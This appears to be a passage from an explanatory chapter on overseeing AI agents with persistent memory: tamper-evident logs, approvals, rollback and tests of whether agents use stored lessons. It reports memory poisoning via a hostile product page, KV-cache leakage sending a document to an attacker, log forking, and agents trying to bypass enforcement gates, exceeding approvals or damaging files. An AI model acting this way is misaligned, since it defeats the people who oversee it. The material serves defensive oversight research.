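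The lower rows of the table seem more informative. Removing the links between inputs and outputs lowered the score the most, cutting it in half, and those are the links the clinic manager followed from the prompt to the email. A log of tool calls would have shown her only the order of the calls. Most of the records were around 500 bytes each, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte. They also took little computation to produce, except for checks that need a model, such as whether a summary has kept an instruction in different words.

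### Protecting the log from changes

An auditor can rely on the log only if nobody can alter it undetected. The usual protection is hash chaining, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes "3 days" to "6 days" in event 32, the hash of that event changes and no longer matches the one stored in event 33.

The chain doesn't prevent changes, and it exposes them only if the person making them can't rewrite what follows. Anyone with full access could edit event 32 and recompute every later hash, and the chain would look intact, so the agent must not be able to write to the log. The agent can already change its memory and its surroundings, and a rollback may remove part of its history, so Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a separate store. They also have the harness write each entry, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. False entries can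 still enter the records that the log describes through outside text, although provenance labels attached by the harness help an auditor spot them.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Hash chaining alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event holds its hash. They closed this gap by sealing events in batches of 100 with a combined hash.

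Neither method exposed a fork, where an operator keeps two complete logs and shows a different one to each auditor, because each log is consistent with itself. To catch this, the system publishes a 32-byte hash of each batch on a public blockchain, where the operator can't later replace it. Every alternative version then failed to match the published hashes. The paper estimates the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events. It considers hash chains on write-once storage enough for audits within a single organisation, and the clinic would hardly need more.

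The log's structure also made it easier to search. In one of the incidents Bindschaedler and colleagues invented, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The comparison somewhat overstates the structured log's advantage, because they chose both the questions and the fields.

They acknowledge that such a log can't guarantee completeness, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. It also can't guarantee the truth of whatever someone writes after taking over the machine. Honest mistakes can be preserved in the log too. A bug in Springdrift, for example, recorded a sub-agent's questions as though the operator had typed them, and hash chaining would have protected those entries from alteration like any others.

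The Agent Flight Recorder also deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It records the proposed action, the rules that the harness checked, any human approval, what ran and what changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. These are sensible reasons to omit it from a log meant to settle disputes between companies. But the omission leaves a large gap in oversight of the agent itself, because the auditor can see that the agent chose supplier A but not what it wrote while choosing.

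### Legal duties to keep logs, and to delete data

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that the purpose is to let regulators check whether a system operated as intended and met its obligations. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

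High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only orders gloves would probably not count. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator should check the current legal text for the date that applies to its system.

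A log of the agent's actions may not be enough for an investigation, even if it satisfies the law. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose AI drafts notes after patients' visits. Months later, staff notice that follow-up for abnormal test results has often been late. To find out whether the drafts contributed, they need to know which version of the system was running, how its prompts had changed, who approved its wider use, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with few edits. In many organisations this information is scattered across emails, vendors' documents and configuration files. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a record of who set the $500 limit and who approved each change to the code that assembles prompts.

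Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. Suppose the email about delivery times includes a sales representative's name and phone number, and she asks the clinic to erase them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand this in many circumstances, with exceptions that include data the holder is legally required to keep. But erasing her details from event 31 would change its hash, so a lawful deletion would look the same as tampering to someone checking the chain.

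The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this problem by chaining only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool's name. It encrypts the content and stores it separately. To erase an event, the operator destroys the key that decrypts its content, which leaves the chain intact.

Deleting an event's key has no effect while the key for its batch exists, because software can derive the event's key from the batch key again. The batch keys in turn come from a single master secret, so the operator would have to delete both the batch key and the master secret. It would first need to find another way to protect the keys of all the events it wanted to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

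The representative's details may also be in several places. The request for a model to extract B1 contains the whole email, and later summaries could repeat her name. Ding and colleagues count deletions that miss some copies among the problems of agents with lasting state. Software can help find the copies by following the log's links from the email to everything that used it.

After the clinic has erased every copy of the email, software can still apply the remaining events and work out that B1 was 3 days on Monday. But a strict replay will fail at event 32, because the software can no longer rebuild the request that contained the email. The manager can still see that B1 came from that email, but she can no longer open it and learn that the three days applied only to small orders.

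## How can a person change the agent's course through its stored state?

The agent had placed its order with supplier A a day before the nurse changed B1 from 3 days to 6, so her edit could improve the next order but not that one. The clinic's staff can also change the agent's goals, approve its memories or actions in advance, return it to an earlier state, or test a correction on a copy. How well these interventions work depends on what the person sees on the screen and what the code does after they click.

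### Correcting a belief

The nurse could correct B1 without knowing anything about the model, but she could easily miss conclusions the agent had already drawn from the old belief. If the stock of gloves falls by 20 boxes a day and the minimum is 200, a three-day delivery means reordering at 260 boxes. If the agent had stored "Reorder from supplier A at 260 boxes" as a lesson, correcting B1 would leave that lesson in place, even though a six-day delivery means reordering at 320. Code can follow the links from B1 to the records derived from it and show her those records, but only if the harness saved the links.

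*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and Gutierrez, 2023) presents an early interface for this kind of editing. Chatbots at the time managed their memory out of sight, so users didn't know what was still in the model's prompt. The interface showed the pieces of a conversation as objects on the screen. A user could edit, delete or reorder them, hide them from the model, have the model summarise several into one, or drag them into another conversation. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so it doesn't test whether people use these controls well.

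Dumbrava (2025), in *Belief Injection for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space*, proposes adding beliefs before anything has gone wrong. The clinic might add "Quoted delivery times often apply only to small orders" before the agent reads its first email from a supplier. Dumbrava distinguishes direct, context-aware, goal-oriented and reflective ways of choosing and adding such beliefs, but the proposal is theoretical and untested. It also uses "injection" in yet another sense. An attacker who poisons an agent's memory does much the same thing, but without permission to write to it. If a nurse can add beliefs to the store, the system therefore needs to record that she added them and prevent the text of an email from adding its own.

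### Changing or withdrawing a goal

Suppose a hospital group takes over buying gloves and the clinic manager withdraws G1. Code marks the goal as withdrawn and leaves it out of later prompts.

Removing the goal doesn't stop work that the agent has already begun, such as a stock check scheduled for Friday, a half-finished order, or a sub-agent's comparison of glove prices. If the harness also resends a transcript, it still contains the old goal in the manager's own words. A safer design would list every open task that depends on G1 and ask her which to cancel. It would also state in the prompt that she had withdrawn the goal, since the model may otherwise infer from the transcript that the goal still applies.

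### Approving a memory before the agent saves it

The clinic could also have caught the mistake in B1 before it entered the store. Code would hold each proposed record in a queue and keep it out of prompts until somebody approved it. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate" in how agents handle lasting state.

Code can do some of this checking. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness verify where a record came from, while a model judges how much authority it should carry. Checking whether the record is true is harder unless there is something like a software test to run. They cite a web agent that saved hostile instructions from a manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing its permission checks. A check on the source could have stopped that record, but the email from supplier A would have passed because it was genuine.

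So a person, here the nurse, has to judge B1, and her judgement depends on what she sees. If the screen shows only "Supplier A delivers in 3 days (email)", she has no reason to object. If it also shows the sentence from the email beside the proposed record, she may notice that the promise covers only small orders. The queue can also cause delays. If she is away until Wednesday, the agent has to order on Monday without a delivery time for supplier A.

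### Pausing for permission

Under R1, the agent must ask before spending over $500. If R1 is just a sentence in the prompt, the model decides whether to ask. If the clinic enforces R1 in code, the harness reads the price in each proposed order, holds any order above $500 and shows it to the manager.

Most written rules have no such enforcement ready to use. The 84–96% figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from Yan (2026). *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model identified 870 security rules in them and compared each with the controls that Anthropic documents, and two security practitioners checked a sample. For 4.4% of the rules, a control covered the whole rule, including its conditions. Under looser standards, around 16% had a match.

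Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none checks what a commit contains. A simple block also can't enforce a rule with a condition, such as "run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it would stop the command every time. R1 has a condition too, so the clinic would probably need a few lines of its own code to read the price.

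A developer can't tell from a rule's wording whether a control backs it. Yan found that rules with "never", "must" and "do not" had matching controls at broadly similar rates. The study covers one product on one date and leaves out scripts that developers wrote themselves, which may have protected some of the unmatched rules.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a written rules file with an enforced gate, using four coding agents. The file's effect varied by agent, and one agent's score on hidden tests fell by a third. In 90 steps protected by the gate, one agent tried to bypass it five times and was blocked each time.

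#### Approvals need their own record

Suppose the manager approves a $550 order from supplier B. The harness sends the order, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent receives no confirmation, so it proposes the order again. If her approval exists only as a sentence in the prompt, it seems to cover the second order as well as the first.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents propose an equivalent action again when the outcome of a high-risk action is unclear. They tested three families of models on 282 such actions, in 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

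A common safeguard is to issue a single-use token with each approval. In these tests the tokens couldn't be reused, but the software issued a new one for every repeated request, so the action could still happen twice. A ledger outside the prompt solved this by tying the approval to the action and to the number of times it may happen. Before sending the order, the harness marks the approval as in use. If no receipt comes back, it retries under the same order key, so supplier B's system can recognise the repeat.

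Across 12,000 simulated crashes and restarts, the ledger allowed no duplicate effects. This holds only if the outside service honours the key. If supplier B's system ignores it, the clinic could still get 200 boxes. The code also has to recognise the same action in different forms. In a separate test, 13.9% of equivalent requests passed as new actions without rules written for each tool, compared with 0.9% when the code had such rules.

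An approval can also cover more than the person intended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories about agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed, such as a script or a policy. For the clinic, the ledger should store the supplier, quantity and price, and the harness should compare them with the order just before sending it.

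An approval screen can describe an action accurately and still leave out information the manager needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For the clinic's two $400 orders, a running total for the day would help the manager more than extra detail about the gloves.

Agents seem better at respecting a refusal than at finishing what a person has approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), denied actions never took effect in 300 cases, while agents completed the approved ones in 293. In one failure, the agent cancelled one item as instructed, then asked again about another that the user had already approved. Asking again is safer than acting without permission, but it gives the user another request to read.

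### Can people keep up with the requests?

Springdrift wrote about 26 narrative entries for its single operator on each day it ran, not counting facts, cases and other records. Few people would read them all carefully for long. Most research on this problem is about approving actions, but the problem should also apply to approving memories.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

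The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than separate approvals and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Those 148 actions were about 60% of the group's total. Judging by the reported difference, people who approved each action separately still let through about 40%. The day was simulated, so participants had little to lose by clicking "approve", and someone spending her own clinic's money might take more care. But the participants also had only 18 actions to check, while the manager would face new ones every week.

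Experience doesn't seem to make people more careful when they review an agent's requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. An agent that learned from their clicks could therefore mistake approvals given out of fatigue for real consent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed everything in advance, often because the alternative was hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 cases the request didn't show what the command would do to the files.

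More approval requests can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply, which routine requests use up before a dangerous one arrives. On this view, the clinic should send the manager fewer requests and choose them better. It could require approval for records that change a goal, contradict an existing belief or claim somebody's authority, and check only a sample of the rest. However, B1 fits none of these categories, because it was an ordinary new belief from a genuine supplier.

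Some companies already sort requests by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Anthropic and Perplexity have both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

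An operator can also check whether review still works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the items for review and watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. The clinic could occasionally add "Supplier B delivers in 0 days" to the nurse's queue, with code that keeps the false record out of the store even if she approves it.

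### Rolling back the store

If several records have gone wrong, an operator may prefer to restore the whole store to an earlier date. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides this for Google's Agent Development Kit. It takes a snapshot of the agent's entire memory each time the memory changes. A person can pick a version by its number or describe it in ordinary language, for instance "undo the update about supplier A". Code restores that snapshot, and the agent then reads only from it.

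It is easy to restore a chosen version but hard to find the right one from a description. On two benchmarks of long interactions, ChronoMem picked the intended version 20.5% and 33.4% of the time. It also deletes the later versions after a rollback, so an operator who restores the wrong one can't simply go forward again. The software should therefore show which records would change and wait for confirmation before restoring anything.

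Changing the store worked better than telling the model to forget. On one benchmark, after the store was rolled back, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% on questions about the earlier state. It scored 19.3% when it instead received the full history and an instruction to answer as though the rollback had happened.

A full rollback is too broad for B1. It would remove the wrong delivery time along with everything the agent had correctly learned since, including that it had ordered gloves.

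#### The order still exists

Suppose somebody restores the memory of the clinic's agent to early Monday. On Wednesday the agent finds 240 boxes of gloves in stock, 20 used each day and no record of the first order, so it places a second one. ChronoMem doesn't try to undo effects outside the agent's memory, and changing the stored state could not cancel a glove order that had already been placed.

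Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the world. They froze agents partway through a task, edited the history, and let another model continue from the same point. In the first experiment, the agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan, and the edit to its history left that value in the plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from 319 such points.

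| Edit to the history | Next unfinished entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| A note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| A note identifying the error and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| The agent's action rewritten as though it had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two edits gave the model the same correct value. The note helped, but the rewritten action was worse than no edit, possibly because the model treats an entry marked as done as needing no more work. Pakhomov and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation. The note and the rewritten action also differed in where they appeared and who seemed to have written them, so truthfulness alone may not explain the effect.

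The second experiment used agents that had just changed a database in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps. It separately varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

| | Change present | Change absent |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| History reports failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

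The models did better when the history matched the world, even if it reported a failure. The clinic's double order corresponds to the lower left cell, where the change exists but the history reports that it failed. When the original step had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again 51% of the time after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The false report also included a statement that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the repeats.

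For the clinic, this favours leaving the order in the history and adding a note such as "Monday's order relied on a wrong delivery time. The boxes will arrive on Sunday." Someone has to know the right value to write such a note. In the first experiment, the note helped mostly with the entry it named, so a note about gloves might do little for an error in the syringe order.

#### Text that survives in the KV cache

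The KV cache normally holds no information beyond the text it was computed from. But if a rollback removes some of that text and the server keeps the cache, the cache can still hold information from the removed text. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* with an agent that had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. The agent first explored a branch containing an attacker's address. The application then rejected the branch and deleted it from the transcript.

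Across seven open-weight models, the agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, although the attacker's address was nowhere in the request. When the server rebuilt the cache from the corrected transcript, the agent did this in none of the 63 cases. Zhang and Yang gave the model the same text in both conditions, so only the cache differed. Two models each sent the document in all nine of their cases and three never did, which shows that a model can receive the leftover content without acting on it.

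The rollback function in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, restored the transcript correctly. But the function guarantees nothing about the server's cache, and the document still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the number to 14.

The fault occurs when an application keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Servers that reuse cached work only for text in the current request are not affected. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown, so a clinic using a commercial model would have to ask its provider whether the fault affects it.

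Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a complete rollback has to cover the agent's surroundings, its prompt, its session history, its stored memories and the cache. The harness should keep approvals in a separate store that the agent can't modify. Otherwise, restoring an earlier state could make an approval that the agent has already used look unused.

### Trying a correction on a fork

Before changing the live agent, the manager can try the correction on a copy. She starts the copy from the point just before Monday's order, changes B1 to 6 days, and lets it run. In Nakajima's ActiveGraph, such a copy, called a fork, reuses the recorded answers up to that point, so she pays only for what follows. The software also lists which records differ between the two runs. The harness has to disconnect the copy from the real ordering system, or the copy will place a real order for gloves.

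Some of the best evidence on how people use forks comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The paper's tool, AGDebugger, saves each agent's state before every message. A user can return to any message, edit it, and let the agents continue from there in a new branch. Users edit messages instead of stored beliefs, but they have the same task of finding a mistake, changing some text and seeing what happens.

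The 14 participants were recruited at Microsoft, and all had experience with language models. They worked on two failed runs, of 71 and 90 messages, in which a team of five agents had tried to answer questions such as how many at bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977.

Six people first looked for the errors, spending 15 minutes with AGDebugger and 15 with a version without resets. They read for about 10 minutes on average before making their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but they described the errors equally well with both versions.

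Another eight people each tried to correct one run, with a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to work. Only two got the agents to the exact right answer, although participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand the agents. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

Nobody changed the agents' standing configuration, apparently because participants feared breaking something they didn't understand. Some reasonable edits also failed for reasons that participants couldn't see in the text. One agent could carry out only one step per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites didn't work. A nurse editing the clinic's records would know more about gloves than these participants knew about baseball statistics, but probably much less than they did about how the software uses each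 record.

Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked. One resorted to capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise a whole page. Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the start of the run, where there was less earlier text to outweigh the change. This suggests that early edits may work better, but two successes are too few to establish it.

Because the model's output varies, one good result on a fork could be luck. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. The manager could run ten forks with B1 at 3 days and ten with it at 6. If the agent orders from supplier A in nearly all twenty, correcting B1 won't be enough, and she should look for another cause, such as the price.

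## Does the agent act on what its store says?

The case for readable beliefs and goals depends on the model acting on the sentences it receives. Experiments like the manager's forks show that models act on some records much more reliably than on others.

### What "the agent believes it" can mean

Take L1, the lesson that supplier B was late last time. Someone who says that the clinic's agent believes this could mean any of four things:

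1. L1 is in the database.
2. The assembly code selected L1 for this prompt.
3. The sentence was in the text that the model received, after any shortening.
4. The model's choice depended on the sentence.

The database, the log and the saved prompt settle the first three, but only an experiment can settle the fourth.

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give a method for turning a general claim about an agent into conditions that someone can check. They call it grounding:

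- Ground(p₁ and p₂ and … pₙ) = g₁ and g₂ and … gₖ

Each p is a claim about the agent, such as its role or one of its limits. Each g is a condition on the system, such as certain words in the prompt, a value in memory or a setting in the code. The claim "this agent keeps gloves in stock, respects its budget and is wary of unreliable suppliers" could ground to three conditions: the prompt contains G1, it contains R1, and it contains L1.

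The auditor has to choose the conditions carefully. If her condition for the last part of the claim is that L1 is in the database, the claim passes even if the model never receives L1.

It also matters whether the records appear in the prompt together. Suppose the agent makes three calls each morning, and the prompts contain G1, R1 and L1 respectively. Every record appears, but no call has all three. Perrier and Bennett therefore use two scores. The weak score is the share of time windows in which each condition holds at some point, and the strong score is the share in which all of them hold at once. If each morning is a window, and all three records appear on each of ten mornings but in the same prompt on only four, the weak score is 1.0 and the strong score is 0.4.

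For the clinic, even the strong score is too high, because it counts a morning when the complete prompt went to a call that only compared prices. The manager should check the prompt for the call that placed the order. If that prompt contained all three records, she knows only that they could have affected the order.

### Changing one record and comparing the actions

To test whether L1 affected the order, the manager can save a prompt, change only L1, and call the model many times with each version. The test needs a situation in which the lesson ought to matter.

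Suppose 250 boxes are in stock, the clinic uses 20 a day and the minimum is 200. Supplier A charges $400 and takes three days, which would leave 190 boxes. Supplier B charges $450 and quotes two days, which would leave 210, but if it is a day late again the clinic also ends up with 190. So supplier B's record is a good reason to hesitate over paying the extra $50. These results are invented:

| Text of L1 | Orders from supplier B in 100 calls |
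|---|---|
| Supplier B was late last time. | 30 |
| Last time, supplier B delivered late. | 33 |
| Supplier B was on time last time. | 70 |

Reversing the lesson raised orders from supplier B by 40 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 6.5 points, so the 95% range is roughly 27 to 53 points. With only ten calls per version and the same proportions, the range would be about 0 to 80 points, so ten calls per version are enough to detect only very large effects.

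The reworded lesson is a control. If rewording had changed the orders as much as reversing the lesson did, the model would have been responding to the phrasing instead of the meaning. Rewording changed the count by three, which is well within chance.

If the counts had been 30 and 31, the manager still couldn't conclude that the agent ignores its lessons. The agent might have based this order on price, or an old message in the transcript might also have mentioned the late delivery, in which case she would need to edit both the lesson and the message. Random variation could also have hidden an effect of up to about 14 points.

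*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a similar comparison built in. For each candidate memory, the software compares the model's behaviour without the memory, with it, and with an altered version. It keeps the memory only if including it improves the task score and the result is stable when the text changes. The software runs this test before the memory goes into use, whereas an auditor would usually run it after something has gone wrong.

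Whether the agent followed a stored instruction also affects how to repair it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that existing methods for agents that revise their own instructions can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one that the agent didn't follow. A wrong instruction needs correcting, but a right one that the agent ignored may only need clearer wording, and changing its content could make things worse.

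### Do agents use the lessons they save?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran this kind of experiment across many systems. They define experience faithfulness as how much an agent's decisions causally depend on the experience it receives. They distinguish raw experience (step-by-step records of past tasks) from condensed experience (short lessons a model has drawn from such records). L1 is condensed experience.

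They tested four frameworks:

- ExpeL gathers successful trajectories and lessons in advance, then keeps them fixed.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory while it works.
- ReasoningBank also learns while it works, but gives the agent only lessons.
- G-Memory shares trajectories and lessons among several agents.

The experiments covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though not in every combination. The nine environments were four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of mathematical problems, a simulated household and two kinds of web task. In each case, Zhao and colleagues damaged one part of the agent's experience and measured its success:

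| Intervention | Raw trajectories | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the content but keep the heading | The same |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words |
| Irrelevant | Substitute trajectories from other tasks | Substitute remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute strings of symbols |

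Agents depended heavily on the trajectories. In the simulated household, G-Memory with Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 tasks. Replacing the human-supplied trajectories with irrelevant examples cut this to 47.8%, and emptying the agents' own trajectories cut it to 71.6%. Replacing the lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%, a net loss of one task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the agents' own trajectories lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while damaging the lessons had small, inconsistent effects.

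The pattern was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ExpeL. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it answered 53 of 100 questions correctly with intact lessons and between 47 and 56 with damaged ones.

Detailed examples may crowd out the lessons, but that can't be the full explanation, because ReasoningBank's agents are given only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered these agents' success on all four groups of web tasks, but agents given corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless lessons did about as well as those given the real ones, and sometimes slightly better. Zhao and colleagues suspect that part of the benefit comes from having a block of text in that position, regardless of its content.

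Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, agents using larger models succeeded more often but were still insensitive to damaged lessons. This was true even though each model had written its own lessons and the larger models should have written better ones.

#### Why the lessons had so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The lessons are often vague or don't fit the current task. The model gives more weight to what has just happened than to retrieved advice. Some tasks need no experience, because the model's training is already enough.

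The third cause has fairly direct support. On two further sets of questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 with its experience intact. With either kind of experience damaged, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second, so even the trajectories hardly mattered here.

The evidence for the second is weaker. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, using an approximate method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token. Lessons scored low throughout, and the current task's history dominated in the model's later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action, and a lesson about how to begin a search could have influenced the agent's actions many steps earlier.

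For the first cause, they looked at web tasks where the agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With two Qwen models, 61–87% of these failures happened because the lessons distracted the agent from its task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 19–45%, and the agent more often relied on outdated assumptions or jumped to conclusions.

#### A remedy that waits for the agent to ask

The paper suggests writing more specific lessons and supplying them only when the agent needs them. The same group tested the second idea in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, ExpWeaver, tells the model it may consult past experience. If the model writes a trigger word while reasoning, the harness retrieves relevant records before the model chooses an action.

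ExpWeaver generally did better than supplying experience once at the start or at every step. To check whether the content mattered, the researchers let the model request experience but returned nothing. The success rate fell in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.0 percentage points. This is better evidence that the model uses the content than the earlier experiments found, but the drops are modest and the researchers didn't test false or irrelevant content.

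Stronger models rarely requested entries from the store. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00 requests per task in all three environments reported for ReasoningBank. If the clinic used this design, L1 might stay in the store for months without entering a prompt, and correcting it would not change what the agent did in that time. An auditor could see from the log that L1 had not been used.

More specific lessons also seem to help. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes a robot-control agent that scored 38.64 with saved skills and lessons, compared with 36.41 with the raw history, while using 11.3% fewer tokens. On picking objects from a moving conveyor, the agent scored 0 without experience and 40 with it. The lessons were much more specific than "refine the search query". They told the agent to anticipate the conveyor's motion and to check after a short lift that it still held the object. The agent also received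 reusable skills, so the gain can't be attributed to the lessons alone.

### Could a lesson matter without changing the success rate?

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour but mostly measure task success, which can stay the same when behaviour changes. If a lesson makes the agent succeed at ten tasks out of a hundred and fail at ten others, removing it changes twenty results but not the success rate. The agent can also do a task differently and get the same result.

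The paper's failure cases show lessons changing the agent's decisions. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent's reasoning cited a saved lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, so it answered incorrectly from the order list. Without the lessons, it opened the order and found the right amount, $365.42, so the agent does seem to have used its memory in the failed run.

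The interventions may also have been too weak. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, error codes replace a few words, but most of the advice is still easy to read. The irrelevant lessons contain no advice. None of the worked examples reverses what the agent learned, as the clinic's test does by changing "late" to "on time".

So the study is strong evidence that the content of these lessons added little to overall success, but weaker evidence that agents ignore lessons. Editing a lesson will probably do little to improve results, but a bad lesson could still do harm. To check for this, a supervisor would need to compare the agent's actions, such as which supplier it chose, as well as outcomes, such as whether the shelf stayed full.

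### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Similar gaps appear with facts about users. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gave 16 memory systems conversations containing 1,000 invented user preferences and needs, then tested each of these facts in two ways. One test asked for the fact directly, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The other set a task where the fact should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

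The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the facts it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had the whole history and 54.6% when Mem0, a memory system, extracted facts for it. Health needs were the least likely to affect the response, which is worrying for a clinic.

Feng and colleagues then traced 722 cases in which Mem0's agent recalled a fact but failed to act on it. They first added the original conversation to the prompt, and if that didn't help, they stated the fact outright:

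| What fixed the failure | Share of cases | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the original conversation | 30.7% | The software hadn't retrieved it |
| Stating the fact outright | 53.0% | The model hadn't extracted it from the conversation |
| Neither | 16.2% | The model didn't apply it |

In more than half the cases, a short explicit record worked where the raw conversation had not. This seems to be the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found, possibly because "this user has a pollen allergy" is much more specific than most lessons about strategy. Beliefs like B1 may therefore work better than lessons in general. The last row is troubling for oversight because the record in those cases was clear, relevant and in the prompt.

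*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) found a smaller problem. GPT-5-mini failed to use relevant memories on only 4–8% of questions about long conversations, while retrieval failures affected 11–46%. But a model answering a factual question can see from the question which fact it needs, whereas an agent ordering gloves has to notice for itself that supplier B's late delivery is relevant.

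A model may also need to reason before acting to use a correct record properly. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports a small test in which an agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agent was told when a file's lock changed, but not whether the file was now locked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each action, 1.4–2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 22.8% when it answered directly. Putting an accurate table of every lock in the prompt didn't give the same benefit as reasoning.

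Outdated notes, however, had a large effect on the agent's actions. When a note listed a file as unlocked but a later event had locked it, the agent without reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the harness left the notes out. With reasoning and the notes included, it still did so in 21. These are small models, but the experiment is a good argument for correcting B1 itself instead of adding a message and relying on the model to work out what follows from it.

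### Asking the agent what it believes

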